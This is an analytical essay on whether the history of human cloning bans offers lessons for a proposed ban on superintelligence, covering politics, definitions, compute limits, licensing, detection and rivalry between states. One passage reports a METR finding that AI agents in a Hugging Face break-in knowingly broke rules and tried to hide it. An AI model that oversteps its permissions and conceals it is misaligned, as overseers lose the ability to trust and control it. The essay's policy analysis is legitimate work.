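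Tegmark is right that no cloned child exists and that most capable scientists kept away from people who promised one. But he placed the decision in the 1970s, when scientists were arguing about recombinant DNA. Most governments took up human cloning only after Dolly, and the United States never passed a ban. Cloning also lacked the profits he imagined. Panos Zavos, one of the few people who tried to sell cloning, reported just over 100 serious enquiries in 2009. If every enquirer had paid his highest price of $75,000, he would have taken in about $8 million.

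The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, signed by more than 300 prominent people, asks governments to agree on binding limits for AI by the end of 2026. As evidence that this is possible, it lists the 2005 UN Declaration on Human Cloning beside the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and credits the Declaration with "a crucial global norm" against reproductive cloning. But the Declaration is not binding, and fewer than half of UN member states voted for it, so it is a warning rather than a model for anyone who wants a binding treaty on AI.

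Karpf's *The myth of technological inevitability* makes a more careful argument, drawing on what the magazine WIRED published about cloning between 1997 and 2002. Its writers repeatedly called human cloning inevitable, and a 2001 cover story predicted a clone within twelve months. Michael Bishop, the president of a cattle-cloning company, told the magazine that someone had probably done it already because it was "too bloody easy". Karpf points out that a rogue university team would have had to deceive its review board and falsify its annual reports, and that everyone on the team would have risked their career. He concludes that calling cloning inevitable was a way to avoid arguing that it was desirable, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI now does the same with AI.

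Karpf is right about the rhetoric, but he also explains that science advances in the directions that get resources, and that human cloning had no funding. Companies are spending enormous sums on AI, so by his account it should keep advancing unless governments redirect the money.

People explaining how a ban on superintelligence would work usually compare it to weapons rather than cloning. Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, uses the example of nuclear weapons in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late* (2026). *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk about a draft treaty, covers nuclear arms control, the conventions on biological and chemical weapons, and the Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Most of those agreements had some way to check compliance, which the cloning bans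 mostly lacked.

### The reply that nobody seriously tried

Sceptics reply that several rich companies are trying to build superintelligence, whereas no serious company ever tried to clone a person. They add that a company can copy a trained model at little cost, so one success would be enough, while every clone would need another egg and another pregnancy. The Mindplex opinion article *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* (2025) dismisses the proposed ban as futile. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026), a legal paper, lists human cloning among the "positive examples of red lines" but warns that prohibition alone seldom stops a technology from spreading and may drive it underground or abroad.

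The cloning record can't be used to judge whether a ban can hold against strong demand, because demand for cloning was never strong. The *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, by the research group AI Impacts, looks for better cases, in which people could have expected to gain substantially from a technology but held back because it might harm others, a description that cloning barely fits.

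Korzekwa (2023), in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, draws lessons from three cases that a colleague, Jeffrey Heninger, had studied:

- Reflecting sunlight away from the Earth might prevent $1 trillion to $10 trillion of climate damage a year at a cost of $1 billion to $10 billion, but climate scientists and activists have prevented most research on it.
- Italy banned nuclear power. In the United States, safety rules made plants about ten times as expensive to build.
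- Researchers could have tested covid vaccines sooner by deliberately infecting volunteers. They did not run such a trial until regulators had approved several vaccines by the usual route.

Korzekwa concludes that social norms can restrain valuable technologies, especially when regulators enforce them, and that scientists have the most influence early on. After an eminent climate scientist published an article in 2006 on reflecting sunlight, the number of papers on the subject grew more than twentyfold in two years. Preventing people from using a technology also slows its development, because developers learn by building it. Regulators tend to be cautious because they take the blame for approving something harmful but get little credit for approving something good.

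His main doubt is about who would have profited. Preventing climate damage would benefit the whole world, and no single company could collect the trillions. AI companies, however, expect to keep much of what they earn. Korzekwa noted in 2023 that Microsoft had just invested $10 billion in OpenAI, which is more than a thousand times what Zavos's customers could have paid him. The three cases are better evidence than cloning that people can turn down something valuable, but they do not show that a company will give up large profits it expects to keep.

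### What could split the new alliance

Abortion kept the cloning alliance small because progressives who worked with abortion opponents lost the trust of their own side. No dispute about AI has sorted voters and organisations into parties the way abortion did. The nearest equivalent is loyalty to Trump. President Bush supported the total ban in 2002, so religious conservatives could oppose cloning without conflict in their own party. In today's alliance, the conservative members are at odds with their president. Large institutions on the left, including the American Federation of Teachers, have joined the alliance, whereas Planned Parenthood and the National Organization for Women stayed out of the cloning fight.

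The cloning evidence is strong on this point, although the superintelligence debate has no counterpart to abortion. Sam Brownback had progressive allies, but no liberal senator publicly supported his cloning ban. The Sanders–Casar bill has the same trouble attracting Republicans, because a Republican who supports it goes against both Trump and the party's dislike of federal regulators. The new alliance also has no equivalent of the National Right to Life Committee, which warned senators that it would keep track of their votes. Members of Congress risk less by joining or leaving this alliance than they did with cloning.

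Religious conservatives wanted a permanent ban on cloning, while most organised progressives wanted a pause, and Brownback considered a moratorium only when he was losing. The alliance against superintelligence avoided this mistake, because the Statement on Superintelligence began with a prohibition that scientists and the public could end together. But this only postpones a disagreement. If researchers one day agreed that they could control superintelligence, Yoshua Bengio could accept it, but the evangelical leader Johnnie Moore, who called building it immoral, probably could not. After 2006, conservatives campaigned on the danger of collecting eggs, and scientists then removed that objection by finding a way to make matched stem cells without eggs. The parallel is suggestive, but it is one case, and nobody knows whether anyone will learn to control superintelligence.

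The 33 principles of the Pro-Human AI Declaration bind the alliance only loosely. Signatories agreed with their "spirit", so they can ignore most of the principles without breaking a promise. The breadth of the list helps with recruitment. In March 2026 the Future of Life Institute announced that Ron DeSantis, Florida's Republican governor, had directed state agencies to work with it on harm from AI companions, a subject that would not have come up in a campaign solely about superintelligence. But a parents' group that wins a strict law on chatbots, or a union that wins a say over automation, has less reason to keep fighting for the other principles.

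The closest cloning parallel is Canada's 2004 reproduction law. Its breadth appealed to both feminists and evangelicals but also slowed it down. Because its supporters backed a government bill rather than a declaration, the law is weak evidence about whether a long list of principles keeps campaigners together.

### Who controls the word

In 2002 supporters of research cloning stopped using the word "cloning" because it frightened people, but AI companies have embraced "superintelligence". Andrea Miotti, who runs ControlAI, a group that campaigns for a ban, reports in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026) that Altman has called OpenAI "a superintelligence research company". When Trump said in September that he would call AI "superintelligence", he adopted a word that campaigners use for the danger and companies use for their goal.

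Another weakness of the word "superintelligence" is that people mean different things by it. Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, debated Tegmark in *Superintelligence*, a late 2025 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. Ball said the plan left the term out because it is hard to know whether two people using it mean the same thing. Tegmark praised the omission because he thought it showed how much good AI could do without superintelligence.

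The cloning evidence strongly supports one narrow point, that a majority in a poll may depend on the wording. In the institute's February 2026 survey, 69 per cent agreed with a prohibition, but that was before Trump adopted the term. Republicans who now hear it as praise might answer differently. The cloning case is a weak guide to who will win the argument over the word, because the defenders of research cloning tried to avoid a frightening name, while the companies and the president are trying to make one attractive.

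Cloning was also less familiar to the public than AI is. When most people decided that cloning was repugnant, almost nobody had encountered a cloned animal, let alone used one. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares concede in *Can a technology really be stopped?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that people associate AI with harmless tools such as ChatGPT, at least for now. A campaign against superintelligence therefore has to persuade people to fear a technology related to tools they use at work.

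### Separating the useful product from the dangerous one

A cloning law could ban placing a cloned embryo in a womb while allowing laboratory work. That line was clear, but religious conservatives could not accept it because they considered the laboratory work itself a grave wrong.

The politics of drawing a line are easier for AI than they were for cloning, but nobody knows exactly where to draw it. Hardly anyone in the alliance objects to an AI that finds new medicines. Tegmark wants companies to build self-driving cars and tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Yudkowsky and Soares support exemptions for medical AI if it has proper oversight and avoids "dangerous generality".

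Ball asked Tegmark to imagine a system that has largely solved mathematics, speeds up several sciences, including AI research, and reasons about law better than any person. Ball expected such a system by about 2030 and thought it could exist without threatening anyone, yet a ban based on most definitions of superintelligence would outlaw it. Jerry Kaplan of Stanford (not Anthropic's Jared Kaplan) raised a related objection in *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* (Persuasion, 2026). He argued that an AI that can design a deadly virus can also help design the vaccine, so banning the first ability would remove the second.

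Specialised systems such as AlphaFold are easy to exempt. The objections are much stronger for general models, because the skills that make them good research assistants are the ones that worry Bengio. The cloning evidence is weak here, since cloning laws could target a single physical act and AI development has no equivalent. It suggests that a clear line would not have been enough to pass a law, and that an unclear one need not prevent a law if both sides want the useful product.

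### Whether the companies' support would help

After 2001, the research lobby supported a ban on reproductive cloning alone, but this did not lead to a law because each side preferred no law to the other side's version. The ban would also have required no sacrifice from the lobby's members, since no reputable company wanted to sell cloned babies.

AI companies would be limiting a product they want to build, so their support means more if it is sincere. Much of that support comes from individuals. Democracy Now! reported in 2026 that more than 1,100 scientists and senior employees of leading AI companies had asked the US government to back international efforts to "deliberately pace" the most advanced AI. The signatories of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jason Clinton, Anthropic's head of information security.

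Supporters of a prohibition on superintelligence also have less reason to reject a partial law. Richard Doerflinger believed that a ban on implanting cloned embryos would require the destruction of human beings, but no one in the alliance believes that about a rule on AI testing or reporting. So although industry support did not get a narrow cloning law passed, that is weak evidence that it would fail for AI. The cloning case is better evidence of what might happen after a narrow law passes. When the Food and Drug Administration claimed authority over reproductive cloning, senators could tell voters that nobody could legally clone a baby, and they felt less pressure to act. A modest AI law could make a prohibition seem less urgent in the same way.

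### Banning something that does not exist

Kaplan's article is subtitled "You can't ban something that doesn't exist." The computer scientist Cal Newport makes a similar case in *Superintelligence Is a Fairy Tale, But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, arguing that nobody knows how to create superintelligent machines or whether they are possible. MIT Technology Review's *Good-bye Dolly* made the same complaint about Clinton's cloning moratorium, objecting that it "stops nothing" because, as far as anyone knew, no such research was going on.

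The slogan is false if taken literally. Germany outlawed human cloning in 1990, more than six years before Dolly was announced, and the ban still stands. Acting early helped because no patients or companies depended on the research. Superintelligence has not yet arrived, which Tegmark says makes this the perfect time to set rules for it, but the research that leads to it already supports a vast industry and thousands of careers. For this reason, Korzekwa doubted that scientists could make AI research taboo as they had with geoengineering.

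Kaplan makes a better argument than the one in his subtitle. German legislators could define a clone exactly, by its genes, and a laboratory can test for that. Nobody has a test for whether a system is superintelligent or whether research will lead to one. He argues that the only effective ban would stop all related work. The cloning experience is strong evidence against the claim that nobody can ban a future technology, but it doesn't address the lack of a test for superintelligence.

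Kaplan is less convincing when he says that AI systems have no aims beyond their instructions. A day after news of the break-in at Hugging Face appeared, he cited it as a case of a program dutifully finishing its task. METR later found that the agents knowingly broke the rules and tried to hide it, which counts against his claim.

When the Statement appeared, Ball and others complained that it did not explain how a moratorium would work. According to the Center for AI Safety, the blogger Scott Alexander and others replied that public agreement on a goal motivates people to work out the details. Cloning is strong evidence that this can fail, because nearly everyone agreed on the goal in 1997 and negotiations in Congress and the United Nations still broke down over the details.

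### Acting before the harm

A ban that names only the outcome would also be hard to enforce. If the law forbids building a system that can overpower humanity, prosecutors can prove the offence only after someone has built one, when no court may be able to enforce its judgment. Doerflinger objected that a ban on implanting cloned embryos would also act too late, and wanted the law to apply when the scientist made the embryo. Germany and Canada banned that step, accepting that their scientists would lose research cloning. Cloning is strong evidence that legislators can ban an earlier step, and that doing so also stops legitimate work.

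#### Dangerous traits

Sanders and Casar chose to ban precursor traits, and Reason objected that current models already have them. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* suggests narrower bans, for example on AI that can copy or significantly improve itself without explicit human authorisation, and on AI that people cannot immediately shut down if they lose control. This would partly answer Reason's objection, because a company could keep a model that speeds up research as long as people approved each major step. Inspectors would then have to judge whether people had properly reviewed each step before approving it.

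Lists of traits can also cover the wrong things. In 1994 Congress banned assault weapons partly by listing features, and critics complained that some of them had more to do with a rifle's appearance than its danger. Cloning bills that defined the offence by its technique had a similar flaw, because they would not have covered a clone grown from reprogrammed cells. This is strong evidence that technical definitions go out of date, and AI changes faster than embryology.

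#### Limits on computing

Training an AI model takes an enormous number of calculations, and more calculations generally produce a more capable model. In 2023, when critics asked what "more powerful than GPT-4" meant, the institute proposed using the number of calculations as a proxy for capability. *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future* (Aguirre, 2023) called for hard national and international limits on computation, verified by security features in the hardware.

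*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and two colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sets out the most detailed plan. It would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> calculations and require approval and monitoring for those above 10<sup>22</sup>. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, took about four times as many calculations as the upper limit would allow. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. People could keep using existing models.

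Britain's fourteen-day limit on embryo research works in a similar way. The exact day is arbitrary, but an inspector can count days, and the limit has lasted since 1990. This is moderately strong evidence that such a limit can hold. The comparison fails over time, because a fourteen-day embryo is the same in every decade, whereas better methods produce more capable AI from the same amount of computing each year. Scher and colleagues would therefore also forbid some research into algorithms, which is much harder to measure.

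They admit that their plan gives up useful AI, makes the United States lose its lead, could expose secrets to inspectors and creates some risk of authoritarian control. Ball thought a ban could also concentrate power dangerously. He argued that researchers must build at least part of a system to learn whether it is safe, so a ban would leave the work to one officially approved group, perhaps a global cartel.

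#### Licences

Tegmark told Ball that a law need not define superintelligence. Companies would have to show independent experts, as drug makers do, that a system's harms were acceptably small. Those harms would include helping terrorists make bioweapons and overthrowing the government. Before building a nuclear reactor, he said, a company must calculate that a meltdown is less likely than once in 10,000 years.

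Ball answered that regulators approve specific, positive claims, such as the chemistry of a turbine blade, and that nobody can prove a general-purpose system will never do harm. He also expected people whose jobs or businesses AI threatened to press the regulator to block useful products, so a rule meant to prevent catastrophe could also be used to prevent unemployment. The unions in the alliance might welcome that, which would make a licensing law easier to support on the left and harder on the right. Ball preferred to let courts award damages and to base standards on experience, but he conceded that lawsuits cannot deal with a disaster larger than any company could pay for.

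In a 1998 letter, the Food and Drug Administration told anyone who wanted to clone a child to apply for permission first, which is very close to what Tegmark proposes. The letter was enough to make Clonaid's backers in West Virginia give up. In Britain, having a licensing authority made a narrow ban easier for members of Parliament to accept. Together, these cases are fairly strong evidence that a licensing requirement can work as a ban without defining the final product. But the American agency was facing a handful of amateurs, and no judge ever confirmed its authority, which a company with billions of dollars at stake would challenge in court.

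### Detection, reversal and rival states

Cloning would have been easier to hide than building advanced AI. A fertility clinic has most of the equipment for cloning, and Doerflinger warned that police could not tell a cloned embryo from an ordinary one in time. For AI, Miotti points out that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all the most advanced chips, that one Dutch company, ASML, supplies the machines for making them, and that the largest data centres use as much power as small cities. The Federation of American Scientists followed the construction of one such data centre in the United Arab Emirates using free satellite images.

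Kaplan replies that a satellite cannot show what a data centre is for. The centre might be handling Amazon's orders or streaming films, and he compares Miotti's method with assuming that every speedboat off South America carries drugs. Korzekwa had the same worry. To address it, Scher and colleagues would send inspectors inside and develop tamper-resistant chip features that show whether the chips are training a new model or running an old one, but these features are not ready. Miotti also accepts that within a few years better algorithms and smaller chips could make monitoring impossible.

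Cloning provides no evidence about detecting violations, because no authority is known to have had to find a competent secret attempt. It is more useful for understanding why people obey a law they could evade. *What could a policy banning AGI look like?*, a discussion on LessWrong, asks what an outright ban on the research might look like, even if people could get around it. The person who asked expected such a ban to slow the work anyway, since researchers want to publish and to do something society respects. That is close to what happened with cloning, where skilled scientists had careers to lose. But AI researchers now find money, colleagues and prestige at the companies a ban would target. So although cloning is strong evidence that professional disapproval works, it is only weak evidence that AI researchers would feel it.

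A single violation of a ban on superintelligence would also matter far more than a single violation of a cloning ban. When He Jiankui created gene-edited babies, the Chinese authorities punished him after the births, and the norm against it survived. Cloning a baby would have wronged one child and perhaps several women, but governments could still have enforced the ban afterward. Korzekwa notes that the harm from most technologies grows with the amount people build, whereas one powerful AI system might endanger everyone. Tegmark compares superintelligence with hydrogen bombs, where one mistake is too many. If they are right, a ban on superintelligence that was only as successful as the one on gene editing would fail. Cloning is weak evidence that any ban can be effective enough, because the difficulty of the procedure was much of what prevented it.

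The clearest warning from the cloning case concerns rivalry between states. Reproductive cloning offered no country wealth or military power, and every government condemned it, but the United Nations still produced no treaty because Britain, China and others would not give up research that might someday produce medical treatments. AI already has commercial and military value. Browne argues that no state gains from a technology that nobody can control, so all governments should in principle be able to agree to prohibit it. Governments also agreed in principle about cloned babies, but they disagreed about related research that they considered useful. The equivalent for AI is powerful systems that governments believe they can control.

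A ban by one country would also gain less time. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, and that a pact between the two countries without enforcement elsewhere might last a couple of years. In the full *International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), members promise to assist, or at least not obstruct, reasonable measures to stop countries outside the agreement. No cloning treaty included such a promise. The Council of Europe's ban left other countries alone, which did little harm because a clone born elsewhere would not have threatened its members.

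There are some signs of interest in China, though none commits the country to a prohibition. Pekingnology, a newsletter about Chinese policy, reported that Sanders brought Xue Lan and Zeng Yi, two leading Chinese experts on AI governance, into a Capitol Hill discussion in the spring of 2026. Both have signed the call for red lines, as has the Chinese AI company Z.ai. The organisers of the call say that Trump and Xi discussed the need for guardrails at their summit that year, and that in 2024 the two governments agreed to keep nuclear weapons under human control.

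Browne wants Britain to ban superintelligence at home first and then gather other states. Miotti counts more than 150 British and Canadian lawmakers who have warned about the danger and called for binding limits. The cloning experience is strong evidence that a national ban is the easiest kind to enact, since it needs only a simple majority in Parliament, which once passed a cloning ban in nineteen days. A British law would apply to Google DeepMind's laboratory in London, but not to the work of OpenAI or Anthropic in California.
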